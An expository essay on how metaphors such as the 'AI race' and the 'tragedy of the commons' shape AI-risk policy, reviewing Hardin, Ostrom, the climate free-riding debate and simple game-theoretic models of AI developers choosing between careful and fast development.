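# How metaphors and narratives shape public and policy thinking about AI risk

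## What it means to say that stories shape technology policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is unfamiliar to most of the people who have to decide what to do about it, so they talk about it by comparison. Politicians compare its development to a race, some researchers compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, and lawyers compare AI to a product or a tool. Many scholars of language, communication and law hold that these comparisons influence what governments do. On this view, someone who accepts that AI development is a race is more likely to support speeding it up. Sceptics answer that governments already have reasons for their policies and choose the comparison afterwards. The dispute bears on AI risk because people who agree that competition in AI is intense have told different stories about it and supported opposite policies.

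### One question, two descriptions

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). This answer describes AI development as a race between two countries that only one can win. Seen this way, a rule that slows American firms is mainly a disadvantage, so there should be few such rules. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had drawn that conclusion in June, when he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI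 czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

In July, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced models had described the same competition differently in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. Their description has the form of a commons dilemma, though they do not use the word "commons". In such a dilemma, each user gains from taking more of a shared resource, but all lose if everyone does. Garrett Hardin's overgrazed pasture is the standard example. Here the resource is the time in which people can still understand and control the systems they build. The remedy has to bind everybody, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

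In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) turned that request into three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

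Trump's answer is an instance of the AI race narrative, the story that countries or companies are competing to build advanced AI and that one of them will win. The employees and Amodei use a shared-risk framing, which describes advanced AI as a danger to everyone that calls for joint restraint. The two framings overlap more in vocabulary than in remedies. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and concluded that people must coordinate to slow it. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom" and hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. How often a speaker says "race" is therefore a poor measure of whether that speaker wants to build AI quickly.

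### Metaphor, frame, narrative and imaginary

A metaphor, in a broad sense that includes analogies, describes one thing in terms of another, which highlights some features and hides others. In *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Philip Boucher (2021) criticized the phrase "global AI race". He pointed out that a race has one finish line, whereas AI is a range of technologies that countries with different strengths and values put to different uses. One finish line also implies one winner, which leaves little room for sharing or mutual benefit. He suggested speaking of an "AI Olympics" instead, where countries still compete but many can do well.

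In the literal sense, an "arms race" is a competitive build-up in which each side arms because the other does or is believed to. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, analyses the phrase as a blend of two metaphors that each keep their own logic. The race contributes speed and a goal, and the war contributes an enemy and the prospect of defeat. Stone does not treat either metaphor as simply harmful, since talk of a race can motivate people and races have rules, while talk of war can get people to take a danger seriously and act together.

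A frame is a selection of what matters in an issue. Entman (1993), whose definition Stone adopts, says that a frame picks out a problem, its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, framed AI this way when he asked what would happen if people judged success in AI as they do in airlines, by punctuality and years without a crash. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote him as observing that the public does not tolerate airline crashes but does tolerate significant AI failures. In his frame, this tolerance is the problem, and a company earns credit more for its safety record than for its newest model. Reese's frame uses a metaphor, but not all frames do. For example, an official who discusses AI only in terms of jobs and electricity bills has framed it without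 comparing it to anything.

A frame with actors, a conflict and an expected ending is a narrative. The AI Impacts blog proposes replacing the usual AI race narrative with a "Trojan horse race", in which rival cities each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy agents. The actors and the hurry are the same, but the ending is different, and a city that believes the new ending has much less reason to bring the horse in.

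A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely held picture of a desirable or feared future that institutions build their plans around. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept in a 2009 study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, and tied it to national projects and national identity (Nerlich, 2015). *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, describes how Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to any vision that is "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed". One person's vision qualifies only once others share it and people have started working to bring it about, according to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*.

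The story of American dominance in AI comes close to passing that test. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered his agencies to write a plan for sustaining that dominance, and the AI Action Plan appeared six months later (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Amodei's paced frontier was still mostly a proposal in September 2026, although Anthropic had committed itself to the outside evaluators.

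### Fifty-five analogies and five stages

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, surveyed the comparisons people make. Maas, in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, lists 55 analogies from expert, official and public debate and notes what each would lead a policymaker to attend to. He sorts them under five themes, and under any one theme the entries can pull in quite different directions:

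| Theme | One analogy, and what it draws attention to | Another, and what it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box: opacity, loss of human control | A trick: exaggerated claims, distraction from social problems |
| How it works | An agent: goals, incentives, harmful interactions between systems | A pattern-matcher: bias, lack of real understanding |
| How people relate to it | A tool: reliability and engineering | A moral patient: possible claims to welfare by the AI itself |
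| How people use it | A strategic asset like nuclear weapons: geopolitics, proliferation | The new electricity: use across industries, who gains and who loses |
| What it does unintentionally | A pollutant: less reliable information online | A driver of catastrophe: whether to pause or halt progress |

Maas has no separate entry for "race", since the word describes the contest over AI and not AI itself. The nearest entry is the comparison with nuclear weapons, where Maas mentions development races between states. Maas does include "frontier", which suggests danger and opportunity in a wild space with little oversight, though people in the industry use "frontier model" as an ordinary technical term. Maas uses the term "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so well established that people may stop noticing it is one.

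He declines to rank the 55 analogies. He argues that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but warns that it can lead people to credit a technology with features it does not have.

Maas finds five stages at which a metaphor can have an effect, the earliest of which is innovation. In the early 1950s, Soviet anti-American campaigns denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. Work on computers continued, but Soviet scientists came to see them as aids to human thought rather than thinking machines, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

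Metaphors can also affect which scholars study a technology's impacts. For example, comparing software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to examine what code means and does in society, as well as how programmers write it. Metaphors and narratives can also influence the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who emphasized the injuries that weapons inflict gained support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but campaigners against "killer robots" had less success with such framings.

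During policymaking, officials who think of an AI system as a product tend to turn to product-safety law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's argument, they may then overlook risks that arise while a company is still developing the system, and harms to fundamental rights that are unlike harms to consumers. Metaphors also matter in the remaining stage, legislation and the courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators call the programs collage tools, while others liken them to an art inspector who takes measurements, and a judge's choice between the two could decide whether training a model infringes copyright.

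These examples vary in strength as evidence. The Soviet case is the most dramatic but also the hardest to attribute to a metaphor, because the campaign was political from the start and the man-machine analogy was condemned along with everything else that looked American. The weapons campaigns suggest that vivid injuries can help, but also that something besides the framing decides the outcome. Boucher thinks the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act shows the power of the word "intelligence", because one bill covered machine learning, expert systems and statistics together. But legislators who wanted a law with few gaps might have written the same list. Maas does not claim that metaphors are decisive, and his stages are best read as places to look for an effect. He cites an experiment in which calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" shifted people's preferred policies without changing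 which policy most of them chose.

### The causal claim and its rivals

To say that stories shape technology policy is to say that someone tells a story, people who hear it change what they believe or pay attention to, and someone with authority makes a different decision because of that change. The claim is counterfactual, meaning that given the same facts, interests and laws, officials would have acted differently if they had heard another story.

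A story can fail to affect policy at several stages. Entman locates frames in the sender, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, and a frame that is present in a speech may never enter the audience's thinking. Voters may come to believe in an AI race but have no influence on export policy. A legislator may think about China more often and still vote with the party. A story can also affect officials without giving them new information, by bringing one consideration to mind ahead of the rest. This shift in attention is harder to detect than a change of opinion.

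Other explanations give the story no causal role. One is that people choose the story that serves their interests. Sacks responded to Amodei's proposal by alleging "regulatory capture", in which established firms seek rules that hobble newer rivals, and added that the companies face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites experts who think that both American camps want to contain China and differ only on the surface. The same suspicion can fall on people who play down the risks, such as Jensen Huang, who calls them overblown and runs Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

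Media scholars make a general version of this argument. The prologue to *Framing public life* recommends studying frames as the result of social and institutional interests, and warns that researchers who only measure a frame's effects will miss questions of power. But interests explain who tells a story, not whether it influences decisions. A company that promotes a story for profit can still change a minister's mind with it. The claim that the story shaped the minister's decision is false only if the minister would have decided the same way without hearing it.

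The story of an AI race may also be accurate. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, and that must trade speed against safety. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes this as a collective-action problem in which each firm might prefer a slower race, but competition makes it hard to slow down alone. If the real industry works like this, companies will rush however people describe the competition, and a government that wants to slow them should work on market structure, resources and binding commitments before it works on language. But a model of this kind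 takes the rewards as given, and stories can influence how much a government thinks it would lose by coming second.

Institutions may also determine policy regardless of the story. In June 2026 the Trump administration, despite its talk of winning the AI race, banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It relied on export control law, Garekar notes, because the country had no safety law specific to AI. The race narrative alone would not have led anyone to expect Washington to restrict a leading American AI company. Fear of cyberattacks and the available laws explain the episode better. The law also limits those who oppose racing. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, which would be true even if every chief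 executive in the industry accepted his description of the danger.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things. If speakers choose a story because it serves their interests, they should drop it when those interests change. If the story describes a real situation, it should change when the facts do. If policy depends on institutions, governments that hear the same story should act differently according to their powers. A story has an effect of its own only if decisions change with it while interests, facts and institutions stay the same, which is rare outside a laboratory.

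Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the chain. With formal models, researchers can work out what players would do given certain rewards. This helps them judge whether "race" or "commons" is a fair description, but not whether the description persuaded anyone. Experiments that assign descriptions at random can establish a framing effect, meaning a measured change in judgement or behaviour caused by the description, but the participants are seldom the officials who decide. Surveys measure how many people hold a belief but, unless they include an experiment, reveal little about where it came from. Studies of speeches and policy texts establish who told which story and when. Stone cautions that researchers identify metaphors in such texts largely by subjective judgement, and that citing experiments from other fields can make their claims about effects look better founded than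 they are. Historical cases involve real decisions by people with authority, but each happened only once, and usually the interests, facts and institutions were changing along with the story.

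## The tragedy of the commons: the model, the field evidence and its use in policy

The American biologist Garrett Hardin made the overgrazed pasture famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons", an article published in *Science* in December 1968. Economists, lawyers and environmentalists have since applied the story to fisheries, forests, the atmosphere and the internet. Scholars have had more than fifty years to check whether real commons go to ruin as Hardin described, and to study how people in government used his argument.

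### An argument about population

Hardin wrote mainly about human population, and the pasture takes up only a small part of his article. He argued that population cannot grow forever in a finite world, and that producing more food would only make it grow faster. In *Cold War Pastures*, a history of the article, Locher (2013) notes that Hardin took the argument about food from the debate on the nuclear arms race. Two experts close to the White House had argued that better weapons only increase the threat, and Hardin thought that better farming would fail in the same way.

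Hardin then asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. The owner receives all the proceeds from that animal, which Hardin counted as nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from the extra grazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding an animal, and then another. Because they all reason this way, together they overgraze the pasture and ruin it.

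William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, had used the same example of a shared pasture in 1833, but his herders did not notice the damage, because each new animal made the others only slightly thinner. Hardin's herders foresee the damage and keep adding animals anyway, because anyone who held back would lose out to the rest. Locher attributes the change to Hardin's reading of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The difference matters for policy because showing herders the damage might stop Lloyd's but would not stop Hardin's.

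Hardin applied the same reasoning to children. Parents decide how many to have, but the children use food and space that everyone shares, and he thought that a welfare state made the problem worse by supporting families according to their size. In Locher's reading, the cattle also stand for the herdsmen's children. Hardin expected appeals to conscience to backfire, because people with a conscience would have fewer children and people without one would replace them. This prediction relied on his belief that such traits are hereditary. He was a committed eugenicist, and in a 1950 textbook he had supported sterilizing the "feeble minded".

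This left what Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". For natural resources, he meant either private property or government control. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) point out in *Retrospectives* that for births, he considered only government limits in the 1968 article. He later favoured tradable birth permits for the United States and authoritarian state policies for countries such as India and China.

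### Ten herders

Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and each animal is worth 100 minus the number of animals grazing there. The whole herd is worth the most, 2,500, when it has 50 animals worth 50 each. If the herders divide this herd equally, each keeps 5 animals, worth 250 in total.

Now one herder considers buying a sixth animal. There would then be 51 animals, worth 49 each. The new animal would bring in 49 and the owner's other five would lose 1 each, so the owner would gain 44. The other nine herders would lose 5 each, or 45 in all, so the group as a whole would lose 1. If the others stayed at five animals each, the herder would keep gaining by adding animals up to a herd of 27, which would be worth 756 in total and leave each of the others with a herd worth 140.

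The others can do the same sums, so they add animals too:

| Animals per herder | Animals on the pasture | Value of one animal | Value to each herder | Value to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 7 | 70 | 30 | 210 | 2,100 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 9 animals each, no herder can gain by changing only their own number. A tenth animal would bring in 9 but lower the value of each of its owner's other nine by 1, so the owner would gain nothing. The herders have lost almost two-thirds of what they could have had, and all of them would prefer to go back to 5 each.

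The result depends heavily on how many herders there are. Two herders would keep about 33 animals each and together still get about 2,240, because each bears a large share of the damage. If newcomers could bring in animals freely, they would keep coming until an animal was worth almost nothing. H. Scott Gordon, a Canadian economist, had reached that last result for fishing grounds in 1954.

In this model, several remedies lead to the same herd, worth 2,500 before the cost of fences, officials or guards. The herders could fence the pasture into ten equal lots, and each would then keep 5 animals because all the damage from a sixth would fall on its owner. A government could limit each herder to 5 animals, or charge a fee of 45 per animal, which is what a sixth animal costs the other nine herders. The herders could also agree among themselves to keep 5 each and fine anyone 45 for every animal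 above that. Hardin recognised private property and government as solutions, but not the herders' own agreement.

Hardin's assumptions rule out the herdsmen managing the pasture together. The pasture is open to all, so they cannot keep anyone out. They care only about their own gain, do not talk to each other, and have no rules about how many animals each may keep. Nobody counts the animals or punishes a herdsman who has too many.

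Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied shared resources, agreed that people overuse a resource under these conditions. As Frischmann and colleagues recount, she reported that researchers had repeatedly produced the tragedy in laboratory experiments where participants chose independently and anonymously. But when participants could talk face to face between rounds, they came close to the best level of harvesting. Standard game theory implies that talk should make no difference, because it doesn't change the payoffs. In the example, a herder who has promised to keep 5 animals would still earn more with 27. Participants nevertheless used the time to discuss what everybody should do and to build norms that encouraged compliance.

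### Commons with rules

A laboratory group that talks for an hour differs greatly from a village that has to feed itself for centuries, so evidence about such villages has to come from history and fieldwork. Much of that evidence concerns places that were never open to all. Frischmann and colleagues accuse Hardin of confusing open access with a commons. Under open access, nobody has the right to exclude anyone, whereas in a commons a community owns or controls the resource, sets the terms of use and keeps outsiders out. They also object to using "commons" to name the pasture itself, since the same field can be open to all, private, or controlled by a village.

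In her 1985 article "No Tragedy on the Commons", Susan Jane Buck Cox used historical evidence to argue that the English common was not open to the public. Only people who had inherited or been granted a right could graze animals there, and local rules restricted the kinds of animals and sometimes the number. Villagers called a limit on numbers a stint, which is the same device as the herders' agreement on 5 each. Cox attributed the decline of the commons to land reforms that enlarged the holdings of a few owners, better farming techniques, industrialisation and widespread abuse of the rules. That abuse partly supports Hardin, because it means that having rules was not always enough.

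In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom asked what distinguished the communities whose rules lasted. She compared long-lived arrangements, such as Swiss and Japanese mountain commons and Spanish irrigation systems, with others that had failed or were fragile. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The local official who enforced the rule could keep half of the fines, which was an incentive to check for violations.

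She drew eight design principles from such cases. A lasting commons has clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it. Its rules fit local conditions, and most people affected by them can take part in changing them. The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and how people use it. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and users have a low-cost way to settle disputes. Governments respect the users' right to organise. In larger systems, small groups operate within bigger ones.

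In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies relevant to these principles and concluded that the evidence supported them well. They proposed splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundary of the resource from that of the group. Most of the studies covered individual cases that researchers had chosen for their own reasons, so they do not show how often commons succeed in general. They do refute Hardin's claim that freedom in a commons must end in ruin, if "commons" includes places with rules.

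Ostrom's findings are less helpful for very large problems. Each of her main cases involved between 50 and about 15,000 people, who depended heavily on the resource and lived within one country. Frischmann and colleagues consider it an open question whether, when and how commons governance can scale up. Several of the design principles assume an outside government that can at least tolerate the arrangement, and no such government exists above states.

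The parable can also mislead about what is at stake, because ideas, unlike a pasture, do not wear out with use. The legal scholar Carol Rose wrote of a "comedy of the commons" in cases where more users make a shared thing more valuable. Her main example was roads, which increase trade for everyone when they stay open. With ideas, the worry is that too few people will pay for new ones if anyone can copy them freely. This is a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone, whether or not they paid, and do not diminish with use. Anyone who describes AI development as a commons therefore has to identify what it uses up. If they describe AI safety as a public good, they have to explain who would pay for it.

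### The parable in policy

Locher counted more than 4,300 citations of Hardin's article in English-language scientific articles by August 2012. The citations show that scholars knew the article, but it is harder to establish whether it changed what governments did with land and fish, because both of Hardin's remedies are older than the article. Agronomists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used the image of the devastated pasture to attack collective property, and Lloyd took part in the dispute over enclosure, the conversion of English common land into private holdings.

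State control of land use predated Hardin's story of the pasture and may have influenced it. In the 1930s, after severe erosion on the Great Plains, the US government bought and restored damaged land, attached conservation conditions to farm subsidies and set up a Soil Conservation Service. Hardin praised these measures in his 1950 textbook, long before he wrote about the pasture.

In fisheries, too, the economic argument came before Hardin's article. Gordon's 1954 paper proposed the same two remedies that Hardin later did, exclusive property rights or management by a public authority, and specialists already knew it well in the 1960s. Locher searched Hardin's papers to see whether Hardin had borrowed the idea. He found no economics on Hardin's reading lists before 1968, but did find a later letter in which Hardin said that economists had pointed him to Gordon only after his own article appeared.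 When New Zealand introduced tradable fishing quotas in 1986, economists had been arguing for restricted access for over thirty years, and their case did not depend on Hardin's example of the herdsmen.

After 1968, people with different aims adopted the parable. Aurelio Peccei, a founder of the Club of Rome, which was concerned with the limits to economic growth, applied it to the whole planet and called for joint management of oceans and atmosphere. Resource economists combined it with Gordon's model, and some, such as Vernon Smith, accepted only private property as a solution. From the 1970s, the "new resource economics" school, supported by free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute, used the parable to argue for privatising land, water and wildlife. Its members knew that Hardin had also proposed state control, but they left this out because they believed that public agencies serve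 special interests.

Readers of the parable disagreed about the remedy along lines that their other commitments would have predicted, which suggests that many of them were using it to justify a position they already held. Frischmann and colleagues find the same pattern in economics journals. Few economists cited Hardin in the first decade, and those who did mostly credited him with a good phrase for something they already knew. A 1982 article on fisheries by Johnson and Libecap, for example, mentioned him only in passing. Hardin's demand for limits on births, the purpose of his article, largely disappeared from the discussion.

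Locher's *Debunking the Tragedy of the Commons* (2018) offers some evidence on the other side. He writes that the story was popular in the 1980s and 1990s with US administrations, international institutions and companies that promoted privatisation, but he does not identify a decision that would have gone differently without it.

In a 1975 paper, Botswana's government argued that under communal grazing no individual had an interest in limiting his herd, since other people's cattle would replace any he removed. Hardin's article had used the same reasoning seven years earlier. The government planned to lease part of the tribal grazing land for exclusive use. But colonial officials had complained about overstocking for decades, and owners of large herds stood to gain from the leases, so the policy also had other sources.

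The parable may have influenced which options people considered more than which one they chose. Frischmann and colleagues describe a bias, which they think persists, towards seeing ruinous competition wherever resources are shared and looking only to governments or markets for solutions. An official with this bias who finds a village managing its own pasture will see a problem where there is a working institution. This effect would be compatible with the dispute between privatisers and planners, because both sides overlooked management by the users themselves. But it is difficult to prove, because it consists of people failing to propose an option.

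### Climate change: free-riding or domestic conflict

Scholars have argued about whether the commons model led governments to work on the wrong problem in climate policy. Under the model, every country gains from a stable climate whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to free-ride, or benefit from other countries' efforts while making little effort itself. On this view, the main task of diplomacy is to stop free-riding through binding treaties and penalties.

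Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed the evidence for this view, using quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers. In the 2020 journal version, they concluded that the evidence was weak compared with the theory's influence. They reasoned that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would base their efforts on what others did, and would do little without a treaty that restrained free-riders. They found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not such a treaty was in force.

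Aklin and Mildenberger propose distributive conflict as an alternative explanation. In their account, climate policy creates winners within each country, such as makers of clean technology, and losers, such as coal companies and their workers. The policy a country adopts depends on which side is stronger. They add that the two theories often imply the same observable behaviour, so a government's inaction is not in itself evidence of free-riding.

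In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition looks like a refusal to let other countries free-ride, and the second like protection for domestic industry. Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, represented the coal state of West Virginia. Senators with either motive could vote for the resolution, so the vote alone doesn't show which motive they had.

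Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested the wrong predictions. They argued that standard models of collective action imply neither that countries reciprocate each other's policies nor that they do nothing without a treaty, so finding neither pattern is not evidence for or against the models.

The ten herders show why this objection has force. When the other nine cut their herds from 9 to 5, the tenth does best by going from 9 to 27. The model therefore predicts that a self-interested herder will respond to restraint by taking more rather than by reciprocating. Herders do show some restraint without an agreement. Each stops at 9, while an animal is still worth 10, because adding another would reduce the value of the herder's own animals. Likewise, a country that cares only about itself will cut some emissions to reduce the damage they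 do at home.

Aklin and Mildenberger replied in the same journal with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), which restates their position and addresses three concerns that Kennard and Schnakenberg had raised. The exchange is partly about the burden of proof. Kennard and Schnakenberg show that a failed test of the wrong prediction is not evidence against a theory. But such a test does not support the theory either, so anyone who wants to base climate policy on free-riding still needs a prediction that could turn out to be false.

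Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, derived a prediction from the standard model. They assumed that countries differ only in population. Each person benefits from the world's total emission cuts, written A, and bears a cost that depends on their own country's cuts per head. A government that cares only about its own people weighs that cost against the benefit to all of them, so it sets its carbon price at P × b′(A), where P is the country's population and b′(A) is what one person gains from one more unit of cuts anywhere in the world. A country with twice the population would therefore set twice the carbon price. Similarly, each herder bears more of the damage from an extra animal when two share the pasture than when ten do, and so has more reason to limit grazing. A government that cared about the whole world would count everyone's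 benefit, so its price would not depend on its own population.

The United States has more than thirty times as many people as Sweden, so under the model its carbon price should be more than thirty times as high if the countries are otherwise alike. But Sweden has one of the world's highest carbon taxes, while the United States has no national one. Two countries are weak evidence, but Schmidt and colleagues also found no positive effect of population on emissions-weighted carbon prices around the world in 2020, even after allowing for differences in income, expected climate damage and other factors.

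This is better evidence than the absence of reciprocity, because the prediction follows from the model. But carbon prices do not capture the subsidies and regulations that governments also use to cut emissions, and the model leaves out trade, including the risk that industry moves to countries with laxer rules. The national pledges before the 2015 Paris climate conference show signs of cheap riding, in which countries contribute something but less than an efficient share. The test is evidence against free-riding as the main explanation for weak climate policy, but free-riding may still be part of the explanation.

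Other findings suggest that domestic politics matters. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey by Kornek and others of experts from the UN climate convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate change. On the whole, the experts considered opposition from special interests the most important obstacle, and they rated free-riding as very important less often than most other items on the list. Schmidt and colleagues also cite a study by Levi and others, which found that good governance and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of carbon pricing, and that fossil fuel consumption was a major barrier to it.

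Justin Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, studies how countries respond to each other's emissions cuts. In his model, one country's cuts reduce the value of further cuts elsewhere, which encourages free-riding, but they also signal that a green economy can succeed, which encourages imitation. He finds that countries' efforts tend to rise together, so imitation seems to outweigh free-riding.

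Voters do not seem to think like Hardin's herdsmen either. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found little public enthusiasm for cutting emissions only if other countries did the same, although people did support sanctions against polluters. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Support for ambitious policy in respondents' own countries increased when a foreign government promised to act unconditionally, but not when it promised to act only if others did. A negotiator who believed in the free-rider model might well have chosen the conditional promise, and so could have missed a chance to build public support for climate policy in other countries.

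The remedies differ as well. If free-riding is the main problem, trade sanctions against countries that stay outside a climate agreement may be the best response. Schmidt and colleagues suggest a charge on the carbon content of imports if governments mainly fear that their industries will lose business to foreign competitors. In *Catalytic cooperation*, Hale (2018) also rejects the tragedy of the commons as a general model of climate politics. In his view, many governments lack a reason to start cutting emissions, and institutions should help them start and then build on early progress.

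None of this shows that the commons model misdirected policy. Matthew Paterson, writing for E-International Relations, suggests that it influences how scholars approach climate change, a smaller claim that is easier to support. Governments did not consistently adopt the policies the model implies. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Someone who regards free-riding as the central danger would be unlikely to recommend that design. A defender of the model could answer that an agreement without penalties is the kind free-riders would be willing to sign.

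## Game theory: AI competition as a commons, an arms race or a stag hunt

Climate scholars disagree about whether countries face the herders' problem, and the same doubt applies to AI. Two companies competing to build AI may face the same problem as herders on an overgrazed pasture, or a similar-looking one that needs a different remedy, depending on how each company ranks the possible outcomes. That ranking also determines whether a story about the competition can change what the companies do.

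Suppose two developers each choose between Careful and Fast. A careful developer finishes its safety tests before building a stronger system, and a fast one skips some tests to get ahead. The payoffs below stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, prestige and safety. Each cell lists the developer's own payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
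|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer is fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Small changes in payoffs, different remedies

With these numbers, a developer that goes fast earns 5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. Going fast is therefore dominant, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. Both developers go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which political scientists often use to model arms races.

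A promise to be careful does not help here, because each developer gains by breaking it. But any expected penalty above 2 makes Careful dominant, because going fast never gains a developer more than 2. If regulators catch only half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 4.

If the 5 drops to 2, perhaps because a developer that rushes ahead is likely to lose control of its system, the game becomes a stag hunt. Careful is now the better reply to a careful rival, by 3 to 2, but Fast is still the better reply to a fast one, by 1 to 0. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each leave to catch a hare alone.

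Let q be the probability that the rival is careful. A developer that plays Careful earns 3q on average, and one that plays Fast earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Careful is therefore the better choice when q is above one half. The developers don't need penalties, only good reason to expect each other to be careful. A treaty with inspectors and no sanctions could work here, but it would fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

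The game becomes chicken if the 5 is restored and racing together becomes the worst outcome for each developer, with a payoff of −4 instead of 1. In the original story, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each developer now wants to race if the other will hold back, and to hold back if the other will race. Racing is the better choice only when the probability that the rival will hold back is above two-thirds. Either developer might announce that it will race whatever happens, hoping that the other will give way, but if both race, each gets −4.

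| Game | Both careful | Careful alone | Fast alone | Both fast | What would keep both careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | A penalty above 2 on Fast |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Confidence above one half that the rival is careful |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 5 | −4 | A penalty above 2 on Fast |
| Harmony | 3 | 0 | 2 | −4 | Self-interest alone |
| Deadlock | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | A penalty above 4, which neither developer wants |

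A weak penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. With a fine of 1.5 for racing, a lone racer gets 3.5 and two racers get −0.5 each. One developer will then probably hold back while the other races and pays the fine.

### When talk of a race starts one

Suppose that each developer in the stag hunt thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will be careful. Careful then has an expected payoff of 1.8 and Fast 1.6, so both are careful and get 3. Politicians and newspapers then start to describe the industry as a race, and each developer lowers its estimate to 40%. Careful now has an expected payoff of 1.2 and Fast 1.4, so both go fast and get 1. The payoffs and the technology are the same as before. The description was false at first, but it became true because it changed what each developer expected the other to do.

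A developer may race without believing the story, if it thinks that its rival believes it or that its rival thinks the developer does. But the story has to push the developer's confidence that its rival will be careful below the threshold, so a fall from 90% to 70% would change nothing in this example. If being careful alone were worth −2 instead of 0, the threshold would be three-quarters, and two developers who were each 60% confident in the other would race even without the story.

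In the prisoner's dilemma, if q is a developer's confidence that its rival will be careful, Fast is worth 1 + 4q and Careful is worth 3q. Fast is always ahead by 1 + q, so talk of a race doesn't change the choice. Reassurance makes Fast slightly more tempting, because a careful rival is easier to beat. In chicken, talk of a race encourages caution, the opposite of its effect in the stag hunt. A developer that was 80% sure of a careful rival would race, but would stop if talk of a race reduced its confidence to 40%.

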